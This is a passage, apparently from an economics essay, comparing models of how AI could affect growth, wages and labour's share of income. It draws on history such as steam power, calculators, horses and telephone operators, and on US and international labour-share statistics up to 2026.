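Forecasts for a single decade usually use a simpler method. Daron Acemoglu and, separately, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel based their 2024 estimates on Hulten's theorem, which weights an efficiency gain by the share of the economy it affects.

Economists who agree on the theory of growth can still produce forecasts for AI that differ about tenfold, because they disagree about which tasks AI will affect and how much it will save on them. Suppose AI reduces costs by 15% on tasks that make up 5% of GDP. Total factor productivity then rises by 0.15 × 5%, or 0.75%, which is less than 0.08% a year over ten years. If AI instead reduces costs by 28% on tasks that make up 25% of GDP, the gain is 7%, or about 0.7% a year. These inputs are invented, but the results are close to the published estimates. According to Jones and Tonetti's summary, Acemoglu expects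 AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the decade, while Aghion and Bunel dispute some of his empirical choices and arrive at 0.7 points.

Such weights are accurate only for small changes, as the translation office example showed. With Stage A's weights, ten times as much drafting would raise output by 450%, but the actual rise is 82%.

The theorem also holds the quantities of labour and capital fixed, so it leaves out the new machines that people buy with their extra income. Ten-year estimates of this kind usually leave out AI's effect on research as well. These two feedbacks drive explosive growth in the longer-run models, so a low estimate for the 2020s and 2030s is compatible with explosive growth later. Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation allows for both.

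### Wages once machines can do the work

As long as some essential tasks need people, very good machines tend to raise wages. Benjamin Jones's *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (AI Frontiers, 2026) uses corn to make this case. Farm machinery has reduced the price of a pound of kernels to about 10 cents, but a pound of corn chips costs about $4. Most of the difference pays for transport, processing and shop work, which still take a lot of labour.

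Jones concludes that workers should hope for machines that far outperform them. A machine that is only slightly cheaper than a person takes the job without making the product much cheaper, and its owner collects most of what the worker used to earn. The translation office illustrates the favourable case at stage B, where a tenfold increase in drafting more than triples the wage bill. But Jones adds that the argument holds only if displaced workers can move into the remaining jobs, and that it fails if machines become better at everything.

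Restrepo analyses that last situation, which resembles stage C. Once computers can do all essential work, a worker earns the value of the computing power needed to replace them. People may keep some non-essential jobs, but those jobs pay even less, since otherwise firms would use computers for them too. Wages therefore stop rising while output keeps growing with computing power, and labour's share of income approaches zero. Jones and Tonetti's model has a similar property after machines take over its last task, because nobody will pay a worker more than the cost of a machine that does the same work.

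Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that the world's computers could perform about 10^21 in early 2023. If replacing a person takes as much computing as a brain performs, total computing power would have to grow by a factor of 80,000 to 8 million from that level to match eight billion people. In Restrepo's model, the owners of computers would not earn half of all income until then. The true factor could be far lower, because software may need much less computing than a brain to do the same job.

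Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI. If a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things as people do today, they would earn today's wages. In a competitive economy, workers would move if that paid better, so wages outside the zone cannot be lower on average. Individual workers can still earn less. If computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful and firms are waiting for better software, automation comes in jumps, and the pay of people with a particular skill drops suddenly when software becomes able to do the last task that only they could do.

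The proof assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce inputs. The zone would also need land and energy, and its workers would have to outbid AI companies for them. Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an article for the research organisation Epoch AI, starts from such fixed inputs. Barnett treats AGI as a vast increase in the supply of labour and uses a Cobb–Douglas formula with land added:

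Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

Here W is land, the exponents add up to one, and L includes both people and AI systems. With exponents of 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, wages fall by 94% if AGI multiplies the supply of labour by 1,000 and nothing else changes. If capital also grows 1,000-fold, wages still fall by half, because land has not grown. Better technology could make up for that loss by doubling A.

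Barnett thinks that for many years, better technology may well raise wages faster than additional AI systems and machines lower them. But technology has to reach physical limits eventually, since productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output from the same inputs by about 10^129. After that, adding AI systems and machines would keep lowering wages. Before the Industrial Revolution, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because people died and labour became scarce again. AI systems need no food, so they could keep working at wages too low to feed a person. Barnett puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at roughly one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100 years.

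A common reply appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Barnett agrees that people would still find paid work, but points out that the principle does not guarantee they would earn enough to live on. The forecast concerns only wages, so people might still live well on dividends, welfare payments or charity.

Restrepo accepts that the argument about wages fails when other inputs are scarce, but argues that wages and rents together would still be at least as high as before. If so, the people at risk are those who rely on wages and own no land or other scarce resources. Restrepo also expects AI to expand the supply of land and energy, which would delay Barnett's outcome. The dispute is largely about how soon fixed resources start to matter. Neither model provides a date, and Barnett's probabilities are informed guesses.

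### Demand for human-made goods

All of these models treat a human-made product as equivalent to a machine-made one. People may disagree, since part of the appeal of a concert is that human beings perform it. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell shows that even a mild preference of this kind could keep the labour share high. Suppose everyone's satisfaction depends on machine-made goods K and human-made goods L in this way:

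satisfaction = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

In a model where machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human-made goods only 1, labour's share of income can still rise as machine output grows. The supply of human work is fixed, while people gradually get enough of what machines make. If each person has one unit of human-made goods, labour earns 9% of income when they also have one unit of machine-made goods, 52% when they have five and 99% when they have ten.

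Trammell doubts that this will happen. AI systems could keep inventing new products that people want more than another human performance. American soda companies, for example, kept inventing new drinks, and the original Coca-Cola's share of US soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% today. People's time is also limited, so an hour at a concert competes with whatever entertainment machines can offer by then. And people may never have enough of some things, such as military spending, where each side wants more than the other.

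Trammell concludes that demand for human-made goods will probably slow the fall in the labour share without stopping it. The evidence is mostly analogy, but spending on goods valued for being human-made also starts from a low base. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of US GDP, and wages in that sector are less than 0.6% of GDP. A falling labour share doesn't determine what happens to wages, because a small share of a very large income can still be a high wage.

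### Which measures the models agree on

The table compares the long-run predictions. Output rises in every case, so higher output shows that machines have made the economy more productive but not which model is right. The capital share is the hardest measure to interpret because it can fall either when machines have stopped adding much to output, as in Nordhaus's model with a low elasticity, or when they have made nearly everything abundant except human work.

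| Model and assumption | Output | Growth rate | Average wage | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, elasticity above one | Rises | Rises without limit | Rises | Rises towards 100% |
| Nordhaus, elasticity below one | Rises | Falls to zero per person | Rises to a ceiling | Falls towards 0% |
| Jones and Tonetti, some tasks always need people | Rises | Rises for decades, then falls to 0.5% | Rises | Eventually falls towards 0% |
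| Jones and Tonetti, human tasks shrink but never vanish | Rises | Rises | Rises | Stays near 37% |
| Jones and Tonetti, machines do everything | Rises | Explodes | Falls far behind output | Rises to 100% |
| Restrepo, computers can do all essential work | Rises | Depends on growth in computing power | Stops rising, no lower than before AGI | Rises towards 100% |
| Barnett, land and energy stay scarce | Rises | Eventually slows | Eventually falls | Rises towards 100% |
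| Forethought, people tire of machine-made goods | Rises | Not specified | Rises | Falls towards 0% |

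## The historical record of machines replacing labour

Machines have already overtaken people at particular kinds of work, and we know roughly what happened to wages and jobs afterwards. This history can't settle whether machines will ever do every essential task, and growth models leave that open too. The two cases that are easiest to measure are physical power and arithmetic.

### Physical power

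A person can sustain about 75 watts of physical effort and a draft animal about 600, according to Visualizing Energy's *How the power of machines transformed the world*. One horsepower is 746 watts, so a one-horsepower engine can do the physical work of about ten people. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Nicholas Crafts, 2003) gives figures for the power available in Britain, excluding muscle power. The table shows them in horsepower, and its last column converts the total into the equivalent number of people.

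| Year | Steam | Water | Wind | Total | People needed to match the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | 10,000 | 85,000 | 0.85 million |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | 15,000 | 170,000 | 1.7 million |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 | 20,000 | 350,000 | 3.5 million |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | 10,000 | 2,300,000 | 23 million |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | 5,000 | 9,842,000 | 98 million |

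In 1830, Britain's engines, waterwheels and windmills could do as much physical work as 3.5 million people, about half the country's workforce. By 1870 they could do the work of 23 million, far more than the whole workforce. Machines therefore overtook human workers in capacity for physical work between those years.

It may have happened earlier than the table suggests. In *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70*, the historian Sean Bottomley (2024) counted the steam engines in Suffolk, a mostly agricultural county, and found nearly three times as much power in use in 1870 as factory inspectors had recorded. The inspectors left out whole sectors, such as flour milling, and missed many engines in the sectors they did cover. Bottomley estimates national steam power in 1870 at about 3.3 million horsepower, 60% above the older figure.

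American factories had passed the same point by the time national figures begin. Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment* gives a figure of 114 horsepower per 100 production workers in 1869, or the muscle power of about 11 people for each worker. Muscle power lasted longer elsewhere in the US economy because horses supplied so much of it. The historian Ann Greene puts horses' share of US energy at a half in 1870 and a third in 1900, presumably leaving out fuel burned for heat.

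Horsepower measures effort, which is only loosely related to output. A loom and a pump of equal power replace very different amounts of labour. *Mechanization in Industry*, an early study from the National Bureau of Economic Research, notes that horsepower gives no ratio of machine work to other work, and suggests using the proportion of goods made by machine instead.

Steam looks much less important when measured by income than by physical output. Crafts estimates that the owners of stationary steam engines received about 0.5% of GDP in 1830–50 and 2.2% in 1870–1910, when steam supplied nearly all of Britain's mechanical power and machines out-produced human muscle many times over. Railway profits added another 2.7% in the later period.

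Economic historians also use a mild version of the removal test. They suppose that one technology is gone and the next-best one does the same work, then calculate the extra cost, which they call the social saving. Bottomley cites two well-known results. G. N. von Tunzelmann calculated that replacing every stationary steam engine in Britain in 1800 would have cost only 0.2% of national income, and Robert Fogel calculated that replacing American railways in 1890 would have cost about 5% of GDP.

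These calculations assume that a substitute for steam always existed. Bottomley argues that it often did not, because some industrial processes needed more power than wind or water could supply, even in Suffolk. If so, the figures for steam are too low, for the same reason that electricity's share of sales understates the damage from a blackout.

Steam also took a long time to raise productivity much. James Watt patented an improved engine in 1769, but steam only matched water power around 1830. Crafts estimates that steam, including railways, added 0.02 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in 1800–30, and 0.38 points at its peak in 1850–70. The delay arose because early engines burned so much coal that waterwheels remained cheaper for many mills. In a Lancashire textile mill, a horsepower of steam cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, then £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910.

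### Arithmetic

Machines overtook people at arithmetic much more decisively. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) sets the speed of calculation by hand at one unit of computing power. Someone who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds has about one unit.

In 1909 Burroughs, a maker of adding machines, published a comparison in which a clerk took nine minutes to add a set of figures by hand and a minute and a half by machine. Manufacturers had built fewer than 1,000 calculating machines by 1880, but about 130,000 by 1910 and 910,000 by 1920. At six times a clerk's speed, the machines built by 1920 could have matched 5.5 million clerks adding by hand. That is probably more than the number of people who added figures for a living, so machines may have overtaken people at addition around the time of the First World War.

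Machines' lead over people in calculation was small at first. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, a champion with an abacus beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four rounds out of five. But progress had already sped up, starting in about 1944 according to Nordhaus. In his data, the typical computer of the 1990s could calculate as fast as 40 billion people, more than the world's population at the time. By 2006, machines were about 2 trillion times as fast as hand calculation, and the cost of computing relative to wages had fallen by a factor of 73 trillion.

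Computing power grew enormously, but the owners of computers received only a small share of national income. Jones and Tonetti report that information technology's share of income in US private business rose to about 4.3% in the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and then fell to 3.0%. Labour's share in the same sector averaged 65% between 1950 and 2023. As with drafting in the translation office, calculation became so abundant that each extra unit was worth very little.

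When computers took over calculation, people kept the work around it. In Jones's example, computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert.

### Wages in the Industrial Revolution

Wages in Britain did eventually rise substantially, but only after decades of slow growth. The economic historian Robert Allen found that between 1780 and 1840 output per worker rose by about 46%, while real wages (adjusted for the cost of living) rose by about 12%. Between 1840 and 1900 output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen called the earlier period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English factory workers in the 1840s.

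If the prices workers paid moved in line with other prices, these figures mean labour's share of income fell nearly a quarter by 1840 and had recovered more than half of that loss by 1900. Real wages by 1900 were about two and a half times their 1780 level, though someone who started work in 1790 would have seen little of that gain.

Steam can have caused little of the pause, because little steam power was in use before 1830. Textile machinery is a better candidate, and according to Crafts, inventors originally developed all the major advances in it for other sources of power. *The Industrial Revolution* notes that Britain's population also nearly tripled in the eighty or so years after 1780. Wars with France made food expensive too. Allen's explanation is that new technology raised the demand for capital, so profits rose first, and wages caught up only after owners had reinvested enough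 of those profits. The pause shows that output and wages can diverge for two generations, but it is weaker evidence that machines alone caused the gap.

Handloom weavers did worst. Machines took over spinning first, which made yarn cheap and plentiful, and for some decades factory owners needed more weavers to turn it into cloth. Then the power loom took over weaving. Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, quote the historian Joel Mokyr and colleagues, who wrote that factories "quite rapidly wiped out" the weavers' small workshops after 1815.

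The weavers' experience resembles the three stages of the translation office. Mechanised spinning made their labour scarce and valuable, until mechanised weaving made it nearly worthless. Economists who cite the first effect as a reason for optimism are right that it occurs, but weavers benefited from it in 1800 and it did not last.

### Farmers, telephone operators and clerks

Farming shrank more slowly and on a far larger scale. Its share of British output fell from just under half in 1780 to just under a fifth in 1860. In the United States, about 40% of workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do today. Tractors caused only part of the US decline. *Reshaping the Landscape* estimates that using tractors and motor vehicles, and growing less feed for horses and mules, saved labour equal to 23.8% of what US farms needed in 1944. It treats the resulting number of displaced workers as a lower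 bound.

Most people who left farming found other work, but many of them were farmers' children rather than farmers who had lost their jobs. The distinction matters because averages across a whole economy can hide the losses of people whose skills a machine replaces.

The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied how automation affected telephone operators and the young women who entered the workforce after them. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switches in more than half of the US telephone network. Connecting calls by hand had been one of the most common jobs for young American women. Feigenbaum and Gross compared cities before and after the change and followed individual operators through census records. Young women who reached working age after the change were as likely to have jobs as before, because secretarial and service work grew. But women who were already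 operators were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work ten years later.

This is a fairly clean test because the machines arrived in different cities at different times. But it covers only one occupation, in an economy with plenty of similar work nearby. If machines had also taken over secretarial work in that decade, the younger women would have had fewer other jobs to move into.

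The effect of automation on an occupation also depends on which of its tasks machines take over. Autor and Thompson compare accounting clerks and inventory clerks in the United States. Forty years ago, both jobs were largely routine record-keeping. Accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% while their numbers fell by 32%. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% while their numbers rose by 175%.

Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to the expertise the remaining work required. Accounting software took over filing and simple sums, leaving harder problems that fewer people could solve, so those who could earned more. Scanners and stock-control systems took over the pricing and tracking that had needed training, leaving counting and shelving that almost anyone could do, which held wages down.

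They tested the idea on 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018, judging the expertise a task requires by how specialised the words in its description are. A one-standard-deviation rise in an occupation's expertise went with an 18% rise in wages. The vocabulary of a job description is an indirect measure of skill, and the result is a correlation, but it explains why wages and employment often move in opposite directions, which a simple count of automated tasks does not. It also means that a fall in employment does not by itself show that workers in an occupation have lost out.

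### New kinds of work

New occupations absorbed many of the people whom machines displaced. David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller compared census lists of job titles and estimated that about 60% of US workers in 2018 had jobs whose titles did not exist in 1940. Autor and Thompson note that US statistical agencies did not recognise web designers before 1990, social media managers before 2005 or data scientists before 2018.

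The 60% figure probably overstates how much people's work has changed, because a new job title can be a new name for an old job. Even so, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that an economy contains a fixed amount of work. Autor and Thompson extend the point to skill, and call the belief that there is only so much new expertise to master the "lump of expertise fallacy".

They are more worried about who gets the new jobs. Factory workers who lost their jobs to machines rarely became computer programmers. New expertise may also appear too slowly to make up for the expertise that machines replace, as seems to have happened for decades during the Industrial Revolution.

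### How much of past growth came from automation

Case studies show what happened to particular workers, but not how much automation contributed to growth. Jones and Tonetti tried to measure this contribution for the United States with the weak-links model described earlier. Its most unusual input is a history of which tasks machines took over and when. No statistical office publishes such a history, and compiling one with research assistants would have been a major undertaking, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool.

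The tool listed the tasks that each industry needs, including only tasks that a person could in principle do. For each decade, it then labelled every task as automated or not, with a percentage for those that were partly automated, and averaged the labels to get the automated share. In private business, machines did about a third of tasks in 1950, and from then until 2023 they took over an average of 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. By 2023 machines did roughly four fifths of all tasks, yet people still earned 58% of the income.

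In this model, automation adds nothing to productivity at the moment it happens. A firm replaces a worker as soon as a machine costs the same, so the switch saves no money at first. The benefit comes later, because the machine keeps improving while a person doing the same task mostly does not. Jones and Tonetti say that, without a computer, today's college graduates are probably not much better than those of 1950 at inverting matrices or writing essays.

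Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) then has two parts:

growth of TFP = improvement in people and everything else + capital share × (improvement in machines − improvement in people)

Here "everything else" covers sources such as better product quality. The calculation for private business from 1950 to 2023 goes as follows:

1. Output per unit of labour, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, grew by 2.3% a year.
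2. Some of that growth came from concentrating workers on fewer tasks. With an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks, automating 1.7% of human tasks a year contributes 1.7 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about 2.4% a year.
3. Subtracting this leaves −0.1% a year for improvement in people and everything else.
4. TFP grew by 1.2% a year, so improving machines must account for the other 1.3 points. The capital share averaged 35%, and 1.3 ÷ 0.35 is about 3.7.

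By Jones and Tonetti's unrounded figure, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. The gap was at least 3.2 points in each of the five industries studied separately.

These figures are minimums because Jones and Tonetti assume that the tasks machines take over need at least as much labour as the average task still left to people. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as long calculations, tend to be easy for machines, while things people do without thinking, such as walking, tend to be hard for them. The assumption is plausible, but nobody has yet measured whether it holds.

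They then asked what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950. In this scenario, machines keep improving at the historical rate, but firms can use them only for the tasks that machines already did. Those tasks become so cheap that the capital share falls almost to zero by 2023, compared with an actual 42%, and further improvement hardly matters. Annual TFP growth is about 1 percentage point lower, a reduction of 87%. Better machines raised output for seventy years mainly because firms kept automating new tasks.

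Freezing automation in 1987 instead would have removed 57% of later total factor productivity growth in motor vehicles, 50% in retail and 20% in computers. These losses are smaller partly because they had less time to build up.

The 87% figure is sensitive to the assumed elasticity. It falls to 57% with an elasticity of 0.1 and rises to 134% with 0.5, meaning that productivity would otherwise have fallen. ChatGPT's labels are a bigger weakness. If machines took over tasks at half the speed the labels imply, the gap between machines and people in private business would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. People and everything else would then explain nearly all of the growth, reversing the main conclusion.

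The estimates have also changed between versions. Jones and Tonetti's February 2026 abstract gave a gap of at least 5 points, though on a slightly different comparison. According to a summary of their talk that month, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), automation accounted for around half of past growth. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the labelling many times to see how much it varies. Nordhaus's figures for computing make it easy to believe that machines improve faster than people, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

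The model also has a fixed list of tasks. Jones and Tonetti count tilling soil by hand, with an ox, and with a satellite-guided tractor as ways of doing the same task. This approach suits farming better than newer kinds of work such as web design. If new kinds of work are a large part of why people stayed employed, the model leaves out part of the explanation.

### The horse

All of these cases ended the same way for people as a group, though not for every individual. In the 1980s, the economist Wassily Leontief drew attention to horses, an input for which things ended differently. He argued that people's role in production would shrink as horses' role in farming had, first gradually and then completely.

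Before engines replaced horses, machines increased the demand for them for most of the nineteenth century. US railway mileage grew from 9,000 to 30,000 miles in the 1850s, and over the same decade the number of horses and mules rose by 67%, to more than 8 million. Greene explains that trains could haul freight cheaply over long distances but could go only where there were tracks, so every station needed horses to carry goods and passengers to and from it. New farm machines such as reapers also needed horses to pull them. There was one horse for every five Americans in 1860 and one for every three by 1910.

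An outbreak of horse flu in 1872 served as an accidental removal test, and it showed that the country's economy could not do without horses at the time. The flu reached the cities of the north-east that autumn and then spread across the nation for six months. Streetcars stopped, households ran short of milk and groceries, and undelivered freight piled up at the docks. When a fire broke out in Boston, there were too few healthy horses to pull the fire engines, and the fire burned for three days and destroyed 776 buildings.

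Horse and mule numbers reached nearly 26 million around 1920. By 1958 there were fewer than 3.4 million.

Horses lasted so long because early machines could not do all of their work. According to *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*, engineers had built steam tractors by the 1870s, but these weighed more than 30,000 pounds, tended to sink into wet soil and sometimes exploded. Petrol engines could be much lighter, and once they could pull ploughs, carts and delivery vans, horses had little work left.

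Horses were also expensive to keep. In 1910, about a fifth of US farmland went to feeding working animals. Once an engine could do the work for less than the cost of the feed, owners had no reason to replace a horse that died. Cheap engines made the change possible, but people chose how fast it happened. Greene adds that the change was partly political, because urban reformers disliked horses' manure and unpredictable behaviour and campaigned for cars.

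### People and horses compared

Wages are higher after two centuries of machines replacing labour, but this is weaker evidence that the same will happen with AI than is often assumed, because demand for an input can keep rising until machines can do its last important task. This happened with horses. By 1910, mechanisation had raised the demand for horses for almost a century, yet a forecast that it would continue to do so would have failed within a generation.

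Inferring people's future from what happened to horses also has a problem, because horses supplied only muscle power and had no other work to move into once good engines replaced it. Engines replaced human muscle power just as thoroughly, but people could also steer, repair, calculate, persuade and look after one another. Plenty of work remained even after machines took over calculation. A farmer's daughter could become a telephone operator, and the next generation could become secretaries.

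People therefore remained necessary each time because there were still tasks that machines could not do at a reasonable price. Autor and Thompson explain that this lasted so long because, until recently, someone had to write down every step a machine was to follow. Engineers could not automate the many things people do without being able to state the rules, such as riding a bicycle or recognising a friend's face in a baby photograph. AI systems learn from examples instead, so this barrier no longer protects such tasks. Autor and Thompson consider this the real break with the past, since the loom and the calculator had already done things that only people could do before.

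The horse would be the better guide only if machines could do nearly all paid work, including physical work and care, for less than it costs a person to live. They would also have to learn new kinds of work about as quickly as those appeared. In the past, people did the work in a new occupation such as web design for years because building a machine to do it was slow or impossible. If AI systems could learn a new occupation faster than a person could train for it, new work would add to output without adding much to the demand for human labour.

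Even then, people would differ from horses, which owned nothing, bought nothing and had no say in what happened to them. People own the machines, or can tax those who do, so they could lose their value as workers without losing their incomes. This protection depends on who owns the machines and who makes the laws. The handloom weavers lacked it because they had neither shares in the mills nor the vote.

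## Labour and capital shares in national income

Statistical offices publish income shares every quarter, so income is the easiest measure for checking whether machines already out-produce people. The United States seemed to reach that point in late 2026. Employees' wages and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income (GDI) in the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), which cites Commerce Department data. GDI is all the income from production, and in principle it equals GDP. The country is on track for its first year since records began in 1929 in which employees receive less than half of GDI.

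The margin is small, and the figures are provisional because the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) revises them often. Its *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the quarter's estimated growth from an annual rate of 3.4% to 4.3%. Labour's share was higher in the first quarter. Greg Ip of the Wall Street Journal calculated it at 51% from the figures available in May, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *Labor share of income hits record low as corporate profits soar* (2026). Unless BEA has since lowered that figure, labour's share for the whole year will be below half only if the fourth quarter is low too.

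Employees' pay being less than half of gross domestic income (GDI) does not mean that machines have out-produced people, because only a small part of the remaining income comes from machines. The 50.4% of GDI that is not employees' pay also includes sales taxes, the earnings of a plumber who works alone, wear on public bridges, and the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves.

Pay can rise even when labour's share of income falls. US hourly pay in the nonfarm business sector rose 0.7% after consumer price inflation over the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

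### Two American measures

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes its own, higher labour share. It was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 and 52.7% in the third, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The two agencies differ over which parts of the economy to include and how to treat the self-employed.

| | Employees' pay as a share of GDI | BLS labour share |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026 | 49.6% | 52.7% |
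| Records begin | 1929 | 1947 |
| Coverage | Whole economy | Business outside farming |
| Self-employed people | None of their income counts as pay | Part of their income counts as pay |
| Depreciation | Included in total income | Included in total income |
| Sales taxes and tariffs | Included in total income | Included in total income |

The BLS measure leaves out farms, government, nonprofit organisations and owner-occupied homes. These omissions partly cancel out. Most government services have no market price, so statisticians value a state school at what it costs to run, which is mostly pay, and the school can't make a profit. An owner-occupied home, by contrast, produces a lot of notional rent with almost no paid work. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers it foolish to ask whether labour gets a fair share of national defence or of homeowners' rent.

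Self-employed people's income is harder to divide between labour and capital, because it pays for both their work and their equipment. If a plumber earns $90,000 in a year from 2,000 hours of work, and employees average $35 an hour, one method counts $70,000 as pay for work and the remaining $20,000 as income from capital. A second method estimates the income from capital first. If the plumber's van and tools are worth $100,000 and such assets usually return 8% a year, $8,000 is income from capital and the remaining $82,000 is pay. Giandrea and Sprague trace both methods to the economist Irving Kravis in *Estimating the US labor share*.

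BLS generally assumes that the self-employed earn the same hourly wage as employees (Jang 2024), which can distort the trend in the labour share. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin (2013), in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share*, found that BLS had increasingly understated the labour income of the self-employed, and that this accounted for about a third of the published decline in the labour share over the previous quarter-century. Money and Banking's *Labor's Declining Share* reports that, after their correction, the average labour share was still just over 4 percentage points lower in 2010–12 than in 1948–87. It adds that Giandrea and Sprague have published evidence against the correction.

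The choice of method also affects the level of the labour share. An OECD paper, *Accounting for the self-employed in labour share estimates*, assigned each self-employed American the average earnings of employees of the same sex, age group, education and industry, which raised the US labour share by 2.5 points. A change of that size could move a country's labour share from just below half to well above it.

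### Where the rest of the income goes

Corporate profits are only part of the income that doesn't go to employees. They were 12.1% of GDI in the first quarter of 2026, by Ip's calculation. Employees received 51%, so about 37% was neither pay nor corporate profit.

Depreciation, the wear and ageing of buildings and equipment, takes up about a sixth of US GDI. Owners have to spend this money to keep what they have. After subtracting it, employees' pay in the third quarter was about 60% of what remained. Subtracting depreciation is useful for measuring who gets richer but not for measuring how much machines produce, because a machine that earns only enough to replace itself produces something without making anyone richer. The subtraction also slightly biases the comparison against capital, since nobody subtracts the cost of feeding and educating workers from their pay.

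Some national income goes to the government as taxes on production, such as sales taxes and tariffs. The Tax Foundation, a tax-policy think tank, estimates that capital receives 31.7% of income after depreciation. This is an upper limit because it counts everything the self-employed earn as capital income.

Much of the owners' income comes from housing. In *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share*, Matthew Rognlie (2015) found that capital's share of income, after subtracting depreciation, had risen in large rich economies since 1948, but that the entire rise came from housing. In the rest of the economy, capital's share fell until the 1970s and then recovered. Housing income is partly a payment for scarce land, so it can rise because cities stop building homes. Rognlie's data end before the recent jump in corporate profits, so they don't show that housing explains the fall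 in labour's share since then.

Some recorded profit is pay for the owner's work. A surgeon who owns a practice can take income from it as salary or profit, and US tax law often favours profit. After a tax reform in 1986, many firms changed their legal structure so that their profits would be taxed as the owners' personal income. Jared Bernstein reports in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* that the economists Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick attribute about a third of the labour share's decline to owners' pay that is now recorded as profit. Most of this pay is in professional services, finance and health care, where owners often work in their own firms.

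In an earlier paper, *Capitalists in the Twenty-First Century* (2019), Zidar and Zwick, with Matthew Smith and Danny Yagan, looked at private firms whose owner had retired or died early. Profits fell by about three quarters, so they had evidently depended much more on the owner's skills and contacts than on the firm's equipment.

A change in accounting rules raised capital's measured share of income and lowered labour's. US statisticians used to treat most spending on software and research as a running cost, like flour at the bakery. They now treat it as investment, which increases value added. Suppose $50,000 of the bakery's $360,000 wage bill pays for writing its own ordering software. Under the old rules, value added is $600,000 and the labour share is 60%. The new rules count the software as $50,000 of extra output, which raises value added to $650,000 and lowers the labour share to 55%.

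Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng (2020), in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital*, found that the entire long-run decline in the US labour share is explained by counting spending on intellectual property, such as software and research, as investment rather than as a current expense. The decline is more than an accounting effect, because software earns money for its owners in later years. The result suggests that capital's gains have come from owning ideas and programs. It also matters for AI, because the cost of developing a model is spending of this type.

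Firms that face little competition earn profits above the cost of their capital. Simcha Barkai's *Declining Labor and Capital Shares* (2020) separated these extra profits from the ordinary return on buildings and equipment. Over about thirty years, both labour's share and the ordinary return on capital fell in US corporations, while extra profits rose. If machines had been replacing workers on a large scale, the ordinary return should have risen. The method's weakness is that it calculates extra profit by subtracting labour's share and the ordinary return from total income, so the result includes returns on capital that statisticians fail to measure, such as a brand or a well-organised supply chain.

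No statistical office publishes the income from machines, but it can be roughly estimated. Private equipment and software in the United States are worth about a third of a year's GDP. Their depreciation is about 6% of GDP a year, and an 8% return on their value adds nearly 3%. Machines, including software, therefore account for around 9% of national income, less than a fifth of the share that goes to employees. Computers and software account for only part of that 9%, which is consistent with Jones and Tonetti's figure of 3.0% for information technology in private business. The AI investment boom will have raised these numbers, but the machine share would have to be several times higher than this estimate to exceed the share that goes to people.

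### Countries below one half

The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, estimates labour shares for most countries and counts part of self-employed people's income as labour income. It estimates that the global share fell from 53.0% in 2014 to 52.4% in 2024. The labour share has been below half in many countries for years, for reasons other than unusually capable machines.

Gulf states such as Qatar and Saudi Arabia have low labour shares because of oil. Pumping it takes few workers, and most of the price goes to whoever owns the oil field, usually the state. When the oil price rises, labour's share falls even if the wells and workers stay the same. Mill made this point about land, which earns rent because it is scarce.

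Ireland's labour share is low because multinationals have moved patents and other intellectual property to Irish subsidiaries, so profits from sales around the world count as Irish income. In 2015, Irish statisticians reported GDP growth of about 26%, largely because of such moves. Labour's share fell sharply that year, though Irish workers had not become much less important to production in Ireland. AI could lower labour's share in the same way in a small country where a large AI company books its profits.

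In poorer countries, a low measured labour share often reflects self-employment. A farmer who works a family plot receives no wage, so in a country of such farmers, wages make up very little of national income. In *Getting Income Shares Right*, the economist Douglas Gollin notes that a common calculation gives labour shares from about 5% to about 80% across countries. He tried several ways of adding the labour income of the self-employed, and each removed most of the apparent differences between countries.

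Labour's share of a country's income can cross 50% in either direction when oil prices change, a company moves its patents, or farmers take factory jobs. Some poor farming countries had a low labour share before they had many tractors, so a low share does not show that machines have out-produced people.

### Why the American share fell

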